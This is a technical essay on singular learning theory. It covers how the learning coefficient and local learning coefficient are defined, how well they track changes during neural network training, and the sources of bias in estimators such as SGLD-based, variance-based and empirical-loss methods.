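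To see where this temperature comes from, let F(β) be the free energy computed with the modified likelihood. F(0) is zero because only the prior remains, and it integrates to one. The slope of F at β is the average total loss over the modified posterior. The ordinary free energy, F(1), is therefore the mean of this average loss over β from 0 to 1. The average loss falls steadily as β rises, so it equals the free energy at exactly one inverse temperature.

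For small β, the average total loss is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. In a regular model, each of the d directions adds 1/(2β). When β = 1/log n, the approximate average loss equals nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. Because λ cancels when solving for β, the same β works for every model that meets the theory's conditions, even if λ is unknown.

WBIC matches only the first two terms of the free energy. It omits the multiplicity term, as *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) points out, so it is too high by about (m−1) log log n. In the product model with a true slope of zero and 10,000 examples, this excess is 2.2, nearly half the λ log n term. In some models, WBIC also has a random error that averages zero and grows as √(log n).

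Watanabe tested WBIC on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one to six hidden units, using 100 datasets of 500 examples each. The true function needed three hidden units, and WBIC was lowest for three on all 100 datasets. Adding a fourth raised WBIC by only 6.8 on average, whereas BIC's penalty would rise by 37 for the 12 additional parameters. This smaller penalty makes WBIC less reliable than a stricter criterion at rejecting unnecessary parts when a small model is exactly right.

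The experiment also shows that one can estimate λ without knowing the true function. The average total loss contains the term λ/β, so one can estimate λ by comparing the average at two temperatures. For the network with six hidden units, the estimates averaged 16.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, close to the theoretical value of 17 and well below 36, which is half the parameter count. Watanabe attributes the small shortfall from 17 to lower-order terms in the expansion, including the multiplicity term.

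### The singular fluctuation

As the number of examples grows, half the average of WAIC's effective parameter count, V, approaches a different quantity, the singular fluctuation, ν. In a regular model, ν is ½tr(IJ⁻¹), half of Takeuchi's count, and it equals λ if the model also contains the true distribution. In a singular model, ν and λ usually differ, as they did in Watanabe's experiment with unnecessary hidden units.

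Averaging predictions over the whole posterior gives an expected loss on new data that is about λ/n above the best possible loss. The expected training loss is the best possible loss plus about (λ − 2ν)/n, so it understates the loss on new data by about 2ν/n. WAIC corrects for this gap by adding 2ν/n to the training loss.

A trained network, however, uses a single parameter setting rather than an average over many. For one setting drawn at random from the posterior, the expected excess loss on new data is (λ + ν)/n, so λ alone would not determine test error even if training behaved like drawing from the posterior.

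The learning coefficient λ is also easier to interpret than the singular fluctuation ν. λ has a geometric definition as a volume exponent, whereas *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometrical meaning of ν as still unknown. Changing the temperature of the posterior can also change ν but not λ.

### From the whole model to one checkpoint

The learning coefficient λ in Watanabe's free-energy formula describes a whole model, so, like the parameter count, it is the same at every checkpoint. If several solutions share the lowest loss, this global λ is the smallest of their local values. For example, the loss w²(w − 1)⁴ has a quadratic minimum at w = 0 and a quartic one at w = 1. The local values are 1/2 and 1/4, so the global λ is 1/4.

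Lau and colleagues measure V(ε) only inside a small ball around one solution, w*. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*. In the last example, the LLC is 1/2 at w = 0 and 1/4 at w = 1. The LLC also appears in a local version of the free-energy formula, in which the integral covers only the ball.

The definition requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. If w* is on a slope, about half of a small ball around it has lower loss than w*. V(ε) then doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent is zero whatever the network has learned. This matters for tracking because a checkpoint partway through training is generally not at a minimum.

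*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) partly explains why estimates at such checkpoints can still be informative. It decomposes a distribution of text into patterns called modes and shows that, under assumptions about the model's gradients, LLC estimates are insensitive to the weakest modes. The estimates therefore describe a simplified version of the data, and a checkpoint can be at a minimum for that version but not for the real data.

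The link between the LLC and the local free energy relies on two further conditions. First, no other point in the ball with the same loss as w* can be more degenerate than w*. Second, the model must have relatively finite variance, which requires parameters that tie for the lowest loss to make the same predictions. It also requires a bound on r, the log-likelihood ratio between the best predictions and those of another parameter setting: the average of r² must be at most a constant multiple of the average of r. This bound keeps noise in the training loss from overwhelming small differences in the population loss.

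The assumption of relatively finite variance holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, as in experiments where another network of the same form generates the labels. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the assumption is reasonable for real data.

Even if all the conditions hold, λ is a limit as ε goes to zero, and a finite dataset may be too small to reveal it. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has positive curvature at its minimum, so λ is 1/2. But the quadratic term is larger only when |w| is below 0.1, where the loss is below 0.0002. With a thousand examples, we can distinguish losses that differ by about 0.001, and at that tolerance the volume shrinks with an exponent of about 0.29. Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory) warns that the errors in this kind of approximation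 could be very large for high-dimensional networks.

### Changing the parameterisation

The LLC avoids one problem with Hessian-based measures. MacKay's count can differ between parameter settings that compute the same function, such as (2, 3) and (1, 6) in the product model, but the LLC is 1/2 at both.

Lau and colleagues prove that this holds for any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. One example is rescaling the weights in neighbouring layers so that the network's output stays the same. Near the solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c in the formula for V(ε) but not the exponent.

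This makes the LLC more specific as a tracking measure, because weight decay can move a network between equivalent settings without changing its exact LLC. However, the proof relies on the limit as ε goes to 0. At a fixed ε, V(ε) does change with the coordinates, so an estimate from finite data could change too.

The LLC (λ) can also change when reparameterizing the model if the new coordinates don't have a smooth inverse. The models f(x) = wx and f(x) = w²x can both represent the zero function, but λ is 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. λ therefore depends on both the function and the model used to represent it.

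### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) uses this dependence to argue that a solution with a low λ need not be simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse was replying to advocates of the theory, who had suggested that it explains why neural networks prefer simple functions and so generalise well. Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials and satisfies the theory's assumptions. In this model, an intuitively less plausible polynomial has a lower λ than a simpler one that also fits the data.

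Lau and colleagues accept the point and give a one-parameter counterexample of their own:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. If f₁ is the true function, the solution is w = 1. The squared error is proportional to (1 − w⁸)², which is approximately 64(1 − w)² near w = 1, so λ is 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the solution is w = 0 and the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Halving a small error therefore takes eight times as many bits for the simple function as for the complicated one.

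They reply that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model. It describes how much information it takes to move that model towards one solution and away from others, which can be very different from the complexity of the task itself. They suspect that the two are more closely related in neural networks, where parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave this to future work.

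Daniel Murfet, one of their co-authors, separated two questions in the discussion below Skalse's post: how a model with more parameters than classical theory recommends can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, apart from doubts about its assumptions and about whether training resembles Bayesian inference, but agrees that it is far from answering the second. Skalse called the polynomial example pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. They disagree more about how much the theory helps explain networks' behaviour than about the behaviour itself.

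The objection matters less when λ is used to track changes during training. Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and a data distribution, so a jump in the LLC between them can still indicate a change in the solution. But a rise or fall in the LLC doesn't show that the network's function has become more or less complicated in the everyday sense.

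## Does theory predict a jump in complexity when a function is learned?

Singular learning theory predicts jumps in complexity for a Bayesian posterior as the amount of data grows. At some number of examples, most of the posterior probability can move from a simple solution with a higher loss to a more complex one with a lower loss. During training, however, the dataset usually stays fixed while the number of steps grows, so applying the prediction to checkpoints requires a further hypothesis about gradient descent.

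### When a more complex solution wins

Suppose a model has two solutions, A and B, and B has the lower loss but the higher LLC. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy of that region. If we keep only the two largest terms in the free-energy expansion,

F_A ≈ nL_A + λ_A log n

F_B ≈ nL_B + λ_B log n

B is more probable when F_B is lower than F_A, which happens when

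n(L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The left side is B's advantage in fitting the data, which grows in proportion to n. The right side is the extra penalty for B's complexity, which grows only as log n. A can therefore be more probable on a small dataset, but B eventually overtakes it. For example, suppose B's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 5:

| Examples | B's advantage in fit | B's extra penalty | More probable solution |
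|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | B |

The switch from A to B is fairly abrupt. The odds go from ten to one for A at about 3,900 examples to ten to one for B at about 4,430. Over this range, the λ of a typical draw from the posterior rises by 5. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) calls this switch a Bayesian phase transition, and the number of examples at which it happens the critical sample size.

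The calculation uses population losses, but B's advantage on a real dataset also depends on which examples it contains. If B is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian, the advantage at 4,170 examples has a standard deviation of about 9, which is enough to move the switch by roughly a thousand examples in either direction.

Smaller terms in the free energy also affect when the switch happens. For instance, a Gaussian prior penalises solutions with large weights by an amount that doesn't depend on n. If this adds 3 to B's penalty, the switch moves to about 4,510 examples.

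Learning can also lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower λ. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so the difference in λ decides which is more probable on a large dataset. On a small dataset, the memorising solution can still be more probable if the constant terms favour it. For example, if the generalising solution's λ is lower by 5 but its constant term is higher by 30, it becomes more probable than the memorising solution above log n = 6, or about 400 examples.

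The theory therefore doesn't predict that complexity always rises when a network learns something. It also doesn't always predict a switch between solutions, because if one solution has a lower loss, λ and constant term than the other, it is more probable at every sample size.

### From more data to more training

In the table above, B is about e⁵⁴ times as probable as A at 10,000 examples. The posterior doesn't depend on the training step, so this ratio stays the same throughout training. If a network spends its first thousand steps near A and then moves to B, the cause is how gradient descent moves through the parameters.

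There are reasons to expect some connection between training and the posterior. Training tends to slow down near points where the gradient of the loss is zero, and the posterior tends to concentrate around such points. Cullen and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. However, they explicitly avoid treating training time as if it were sample size. They use singular learning theory to determine which solution is statistically preferred, and experiments to find when training moves to it.

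The free energies of two solutions don't determine how long a network takes to move from one to the other. Solution B could be far more probable than solution A, but if every path between them crosses a region of high loss, a network that starts near A could stay there for the whole of training.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts the waiting time anyway. The hypothesis, based on the Arrhenius equation for chemical reactions, was that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on this change. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and estimated the LLC before and after the transition in the 168 that grokked.

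The logarithm of the waiting time had a weak negative relationship with the change in free energy, which Lakkapragada interprets as consistent with the hypothesis. But the paper's formula predicts a positive relationship when the inverse temperature is positive, so I don't count the result as support.

A second test, on 60 runs of a model that goes through several transitions, was inconclusive. The slope was positive when Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve before looking for transitions, but negative with a simpler detection method. Neither test measured the barrier between solutions, which determines the rate in the chemical equation. Lakkapragada leaves that measurement to future work.

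### An exact case: linear networks

For linear networks, we can calculate how much λ should change when the network learns one more function, because λ has an exact formula. For example, a network with four inputs, four hidden units, four outputs and no activation function multiplies its input by one 4×4 matrix and then by another, so it computes a single 4×4 linear map.

The rank of that map is the number of independent patterns in the input that affect the output. A map of rank 0 always outputs zero, while a map of rank 4 uses every pattern. We can think of each increase in rank as one more function for the network to learn.

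Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for linear networks of any depth and width. For this network and a target map of rank r, it reduces to

λ = (8r − r²)/2 + 3(4 − r)²/8, plus 1/8 if r is odd

The first term is half the rank of the Hessian (the number of curved directions) at the most degenerate solution, where neither layer has a higher rank than the target map. The remaining terms come from the part of the network that the target doesn't need.

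| Rank of the target map | Half the Hessian rank | Contribution of the unused part | λ | Increase in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The first function adds 1 to λ, the second and third add 0.5 each, and the fourth adds nothing. At rank 3, the unused part behaves like the product model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, whose λ is 1/2 whether or not the true slope is zero. Learning the fourth function only makes that slope non-zero, so the total λ stays at 8.

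The multiplicity falls from 2 to 1, which raises the free-energy penalty by log log n, but even a perfect measurement of λ would not detect the fourth function.

Half the Hessian rank increases at every step, so it is the more sensitive measure in this comparison. But it varies a lot between solutions that compute the same function. For example, the network outputs zero when both matrices are zero, which gives no curved directions and a half-rank of 0. It also outputs zero when only the second matrix is zero and the first is invertible, which gives 16 curved directions and a half-rank of 8.

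The LLC varies less, from 6 at the first of these solutions to 8 at the second, but it can still change when a network moves between solutions that compute the same function and have different local geometry. A change in the LLC therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has learned a new function.

The pattern also depends on the width of the hidden layer. With eight hidden units instead of four, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 8 and a multiplicity of 1 for every rank from 0 to 4. The exact λ is therefore the same whether the network has learned none of the four functions or all of them. A single 4×4 matrix without a hidden layer also has λ = 8 at every rank, because it is a regular model with 16 parameters.

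*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that adding layers to a linear network creates degenerate solutions without adding new functions. It uses Aoyagi's formula to test samplers against known values of λ.

Each row of the table describes a network that has completely solved a different task, so the rows don't show how complexity changes as one network trains. Earlier research found that linear networks learn the strongest patterns first, so a network learning a rank-4 map may pass close to a rank-2 approximation. But that approximation is not a minimum of the rank-4 loss. The exact LLC requires a minimum, so the table doesn't give the LLC at that checkpoint.

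### Jumps in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues compared points on one training run using the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In their version, the network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one input is non-zero at a time.

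The network has 18 parameters: two weights and one bias for each input. We can draw the two weights for an input as an arrow in a plane. In many of the known solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A network whose arrows form a pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact loss and λ of three such solutions:

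| Solution | Output for the sixth input | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | Always 1/12, its average value | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | A reconstruction of the input | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

For these solutions, λ is half the number of directions in which the parameters can't move without changing the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions for the hexagon. In the ordinary pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary, which frees three more directions. Learning to represent the sixth input constrains these three directions, so λ rises by 1.5.

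Here the theory does predict a jump when the network learns a new function, but the size of the jump is weak evidence of what the network learned. λ also rises by 1.5 when the network only learns to output the average value of the sixth input every time. Going from that constant output to actually reconstructing the input reduces the loss further but doesn't change λ.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon as data grow. The two differ by 0.0206 in loss and 1.5 in λ. Together with a constant term of 2.75 from the prior, these differences give a predicted switch at 601 examples. The researchers drew posterior samples for ten datasets at each sample size and classified each sample by its number of corners and positive biases. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

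This is good evidence that the formula can work on quite small datasets, even though the theory describes the limit of large n. But the close agreement depends on the constant term. Without it, the formula would predict about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues approximated that term from the prior alone and acknowledge that the lower-order terms are not well understood. They also warn against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where their classification of the samples becomes less certain.

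Chen and colleagues next trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square, and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. They chose this start because it encourages the network to pass through solutions with high loss. In the runs with a transition, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each fall. They call this pattern "opposing staircases".

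Only about a quarter of 30 runs had a transition. In another 400 runs, which started from posterior samples, the loss again levelled off at values matching the known solutions, and solutions with lower loss had higher LLC estimates. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the exact LLC, so the order of the estimates is more trustworthy than their size.

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis links these jumps to the Bayesian ones. Under this hypothesis, when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. Because training lowers the loss, a Bayesian switch in the same direction normally requires λ to rise. Every transition Chen and colleagues saw in training came with a rise in the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis suggests. The free-energy formula also gave a plausible critical sample size for most of them,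 but for two the predicted size was so small that the analysis was inconclusive.

However, the free energy can favour a more complex solution without a jump ever appearing during training. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they never saw training make that switch. This was true even with 1,000 examples, where the same formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the ordinary pentagon. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier, or that the move may be very unlikely at any one step.

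### How often do clean jumps appear?

In a LessWrong forum post, Neubauer and Assis reproduced Chen and colleagues' experiment and extended it to about 4,000 runs. They varied how many inputs were active at once and used two kinds of starting point, with 200 random seeds for each combination. Solutions with lower loss generally had higher LLC estimates, so the relationship holds beyond a few selected runs. Many runs that started near a square stayed there, often because some inputs began with small weights and a large negative bias and never recovered.

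These results come from comparing loss and LLC across many networks, which is weaker evidence for tracking than a jump at a known moment in one run. Neubauer and Assis also found that the size of the LLC estimates depended heavily on the sampler's settings. They advise comparing only relative changes, and only between networks trained on equally sparse data.

In a smaller experiment posted on a forum in 2026, the experimenter looked for the jump directly by training the toy model with 20 random seeds and tracking its effective rank, a continuous measure of how many dimensions the weights use. Only about a quarter of the runs clearly showed the expected transition, a long plateau at about 1.81 followed by a jump to 2. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the middle of the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

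The low proportion fits Chen and colleagues' own results, although the two experiments define a transition differently. The low proportion matters for using the LLC as a detector, because a single well-chosen run can make the relationship look much more regular than it is. The timing was also less helpful than hoped, because the LLC rose with the jump in rank, well after the features emerged at around step 700.

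The experimenter then varied the sparsity, or how often inputs are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps only two features, which it can represent without superposition, so the jump in rank doesn't occur. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at a sparsity of 0.7, where the jump can occur. The experimenter concluded that this falsifies the claim that LLC drift tracks the formation of circuits, the internal mechanisms that carry out a computation.

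That conclusion is too strong. A network at a sparsity of 0.3 still has to learn its two features, so it isn't a control in which nothing new appears. The comparison is also between two data distributions. λ depends on the data, and Neubauer and Assis warn against comparing LLC estimates in this way. Total drift over a run also doesn't show whether complexity jumps between nearby checkpoints, since a run could have both a large, smooth drift and a clear jump. Finally, a threefold difference is hard to interpret without knowing the scatter in the estimates.

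The result is evidence against treating every large change in the LLC as a sign of a new circuit. A better test of specificity would keep the data and sampler settings fixed, and compare how much the LLC changes around a known transition with how much it changes during training when the network's function stays the same.

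## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and where does bias enter?

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a trained language model or image classifier, so any plot of the LLC over training shows estimates. Lau and colleagues derived the usual estimator from the local free energy. Even with perfect sampling, its value depends on the size of the dataset, the temperature, the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint and the slope of the loss there, as well as on the network's local geometry.

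### The estimator step by step

The free energy of a small region around a checkpoint w* is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ log n. If we knew the free energy, we could estimate λ by subtracting the checkpoint's total loss, nLₙ(w*), and dividing by log n. However, calculating it requires integrating over every parameter in the network, and it's hard to keep a sampler strictly inside a small region.

Lau and colleagues therefore make two substitutions. Instead of a ball with a hard edge, they use a spring-like pull towards the checkpoint, with strength γ. Instead of the free energy, they use the average total loss at inverse temperature β = 1/log n, as WBIC does for a whole model. The sampler draws parameters with probability proportional to

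exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Start at the checkpoint and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds the pull towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise.
2. Once the sampler has settled, average the loss over the parameters it visits.
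3. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss.
4. Multiply by nβ, which is n/log n.

With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086. If the checkpoint's loss is 0.500 and the average loss nearby is 0.520, the estimate is 21.7. A solution gets a low estimate if its loss barely rises when its weights change slightly. Because nβ multiplies the difference between the two losses, an error of 0.001 in either one changes the estimate by about 1.

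### For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half of MacKay's count

Suppose the checkpoint is at the minimum of a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature h, the sampled parameter has variance 1/(nβh + γ). Its average contribution to the loss is half the curvature times this variance. Multiplying by nβ gives

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

This is half of one term in MacKay's count of well-determined parameters, with nβh as the curvature from the data and γ as the penalty. For example, take three directions with curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0.001, and let nβ be 1,000:

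| Curvature | nβ × curvature | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| Sum | | 1.245 | 0.750 |

The true λ is 1.5, because all three directions curve and each contributes ½. At γ = 1 the estimate is 17% too low, and at γ = 100 it is half the true value.

Sampling works better than MacKay's formula when the loss isn't quadratic. For the loss w⁴, MacKay's count is zero, while the sampling estimate with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 is 0.247, close to the true λ of 1/4. But a strong pull again makes the estimate too low, and at γ = 100 it falls to 0.096.

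### Localisation

If γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. Doubling every curvature then doubles the estimate, even though the exact LLC doesn't depend on the strength of the curvature.

This could matter a lot in a large network. Suppose a million directions each have nβh = 0.001. They contribute about 500 to the estimate at γ = 1 and about 50 at γ = 10, but their true contribution is 500,000. If they were exactly flat, they would contribute nothing. We can't tell from an estimate at one value of γ whether a network has a few strongly curved directions or many weakly curved ones.

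The pull also undoes some of the LLC's advantage over Hessian-based counts. In the product model, the equivalent settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) have the same LLC, but their estimates can be 0.28 and 0.39, each half the corresponding MacKay count. The difference disappears when the data outweigh the pull. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) rescaled the weights of small networks without changing their outputs. The estimates stayed the same as long as they also adjusted the sampler's steps for each parameter.

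Lau and colleagues have not proved that replacing the ball with a pull gives the correct LLC. They show that the average total loss matches the two largest terms in the free energy of the version with the pull. They conjecture that the coefficient of log n in that free energy equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the conditions and the proof to future work. When the sampler moves into a region of lower loss or becomes unstable, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

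### Finite data and temperature

The sampler explores differences in loss of around 1/(nβ) per effective direction, which may be too large to reveal the exact LLC. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w², whose true λ is 1/2, a perfect sampler without any pull gives these estimates:

| Examples (n) | nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 9,100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| About 1.4 million | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| About 190 million | 10 million | 0.50 |

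With 9,100 examples, the sampler mostly sees the quartic part of the loss, so the estimate is close to 1/4.

Cullen and colleagues suggest correcting for the bias by estimating the LLC at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extending the fitted line to 1/log(nβ) = 0. This assumes that the bias is proportional to 1/log(nβ). In the table above it isn't, and extending a line through the first two estimates gives 0.69, which overshoots the true value by almost as much as the first estimate fell short. Raising nβ also reduces the bias, but the sampler then moves less and its estimates become noisier.

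A related approach estimates λ as the slope of the average total loss against 1/β, so it doesn't need the checkpoint's loss. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, a theoretical study of a popular fine-tuning method, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) point out that this relationship need not be linear for finite n, especially in deep models. The slope therefore depends on the temperatures chosen. They reduce this dependence by fitting a local quadratic curve instead of a line.

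WBIC's random error can also affect the estimate. After division by log n, this error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from 10,000 examples to 100 million reduces it by 29%. Running the sampler for longer doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from which examples are in the dataset.

### Multiplicity

The LLC's multiplicity, m, also biases the estimate when it is above 1, because part of the logarithmic factor in the volume formula is absorbed into the estimate of λ. To leading order, this makes the estimate too low by (m − 1)/log(nβ), which shrinks slowly as nβ grows.

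The loss u²v² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) derives the estimate of λ that a perfect sampler would give for this loss with a spring-like pull of strength γ. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, the estimate is 0.43. The shortfall of 0.07 depends on the logarithm of nβ/γ², so halving it at the same γ would require an nβ about 1.4 million times as large.

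Cullen and colleagues' line can partly remove a shortfall of this form. However, a researcher studying a real network doesn't know m, which can change during training. In the linear network with four hidden units, learning the fourth function lowers m but leaves λ unchanged, so the estimate could rise slightly.

### Reusing the training data

Training finds a low point of the training loss, not of the population loss. The estimator then uses the same examples to measure how the loss rises around that point.

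In a regular model with k parameters, the estimate at the training minimum is k/2, which is correct. The estimate at the true population minimum is too low by a fraction β, or 11% with 10,000 examples, because the training loss there is higher by k/(2n) on average.

Memorising noise in the training data could raise the estimate. Suppose memorisation lowers the checkpoint's training loss by 0.01, but small changes to the weights remove this gain, so the average loss nearby stays the same. With 10,000 examples, the estimate rises by 10.9. Some of this rise reflects the memorised solution's real sensitivity to weight changes, but that sensitivity is a property of the training loss, while the LLC is defined by the population loss.

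Lau and colleagues looked for this problem in deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the correct λ. They generated networks with up to 100 million parameters and estimated the LLC at a known population minimum and at a minimum found by training. The estimates were accurate in both cases, which is the best evidence that the method can work on large networks.

The test was easier than a real application, though. The labels contained essentially no noise, so there was nothing to memorise, and parameters that fitted the training data perfectly would normally fit the population too. The datasets had 100,000 to a million examples and the inputs were large, between −10 and 10, so the curvature from the data probably outweighed the pull (γ = 1) in most curved directions. Small curvatures and noisy labels are more likely in networks trained on real data.

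Lau and colleagues had no true learning coefficients for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they kept the sampler's settings fixed and compared only the relative values of their estimates. They also removed negative estimates and failed sampling runs by hand. Both were rare, but removing negative estimates raises the average, and such estimates are most likely when a checkpoint is far from a minimum.

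### A checkpoint on a slope

The estimator can give negative values at a checkpoint that isn't at a minimum. The simplest case is a loss that is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature:

L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x

The sampler draws x with probability proportional to exp(−nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²). Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian centred at −nβg/γ, so the sampler settles downhill from the checkpoint. The average loss there is lower than the checkpoint's loss by nβ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of

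−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

With nβ = 1,000, a gradient of length 0.01 and γ = 1, the estimate is −100. This number measures only how far downhill the sampler can move against the pull, not degeneracy.

On a real loss surface, curvature adds a positive amount to the slope's negative contribution. If curvature contributes 150 and the slope −100, the estimate is 50, and the error can't be detected from that number alone. So although a negative estimate is a useful warning, a positive one doesn't mean that the checkpoint is close enough to a minimum.

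This bias can create a trend during training because the gradient usually shrinks as training slows. If the gradient's length halves from 0.01 to 0.005 while the curvature stays the same, the slope's contribution goes from −100 to −25, and the estimated LLC rises by 75. That rise could look like growing complexity even though only the slope has decreased.

A stronger pull reduces the problem. At γ = 100, the slope of length 0.01 contributes −1 instead of −100. But in the quadratic example, the same increase in γ lowered the estimate from 1.245 to 0.75, further from the true 1.5. Lau and colleagues also suggest smaller steps or shorter sampling runs, which keep the sampler from reaching lower-loss regions but may stop it from exploring enough.

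### Imai's variance estimator

One way to avoid the checkpoint's loss is to measure how much the sampled losses vary, instead of how high they are on average. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed

λ̂ = β² × variance of the total loss

or equivalently (nβ)² times the variance of Lₙ. Because the average total loss contains the term λ/β, it falls at a rate of about λ/β² as β rises. By a standard identity, this rate equals the variance of the total loss across samples. Multiplying the variance by β² then gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the estimator needs no reference point and can't be negative if the losses are exact.

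Imai tested the estimator by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, a singular model with λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000 examples. The bias shrank, but the standard deviation stayed at 0.14, which is consistent with an error that depends on √(log n). Averaging the estimates from 100 simulated datasets reduced the standard deviation to 0.013. Such averaging is possible when the true distribution is known, but a developer studying a checkpoint usually has only one training set.

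The variance estimator doesn't avoid the other biases. For a quadratic loss with a pull, each direction contributes half the square of the fraction nβh/(nβh + γ). With the same three curvatures and nβ = 1,000, the estimate is 1.115 at γ = 1 and 0.615 at γ = 100. The pull lowers this estimate more than the mean-based one because the fraction, which is below 1, is squared.

On a plain slope, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the negative of the mean-based estimate. In the earlier example, it is +100 instead of −100. As the gradient shrinks during training, the gradient's contribution makes a mean-based estimate rise and a variance-based estimate fall, even if the curvature stays the same.

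### An estimator based on the empirical loss

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, keep the average loss but change what they subtract from it. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (WBIC − nTₙ) / log n

Here Tₙ is the empirical loss, the same training loss that WAIC starts from, with predictions averaged over the ordinary posterior (β = 1). The method doesn't need a single parameter setting as a reference, but it does need a second set of samples, drawn at a different temperature.

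They compared the estimators on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, using data from a single Poisson distribution. The true λ was again 0.75, and each of the 300 datasets had 750 examples:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
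| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

Watanabe's two-temperature method divides the difference in loss at two temperatures by the difference in 1/β. When the temperatures are close, the divisor is small, so the estimates scatter widely. The variance estimator is the limit of this method as the gap between the temperatures goes to zero. The empirical-loss estimator divides by the full log n, and Takio and Suzuki suggest that this is why it has the least scatter.

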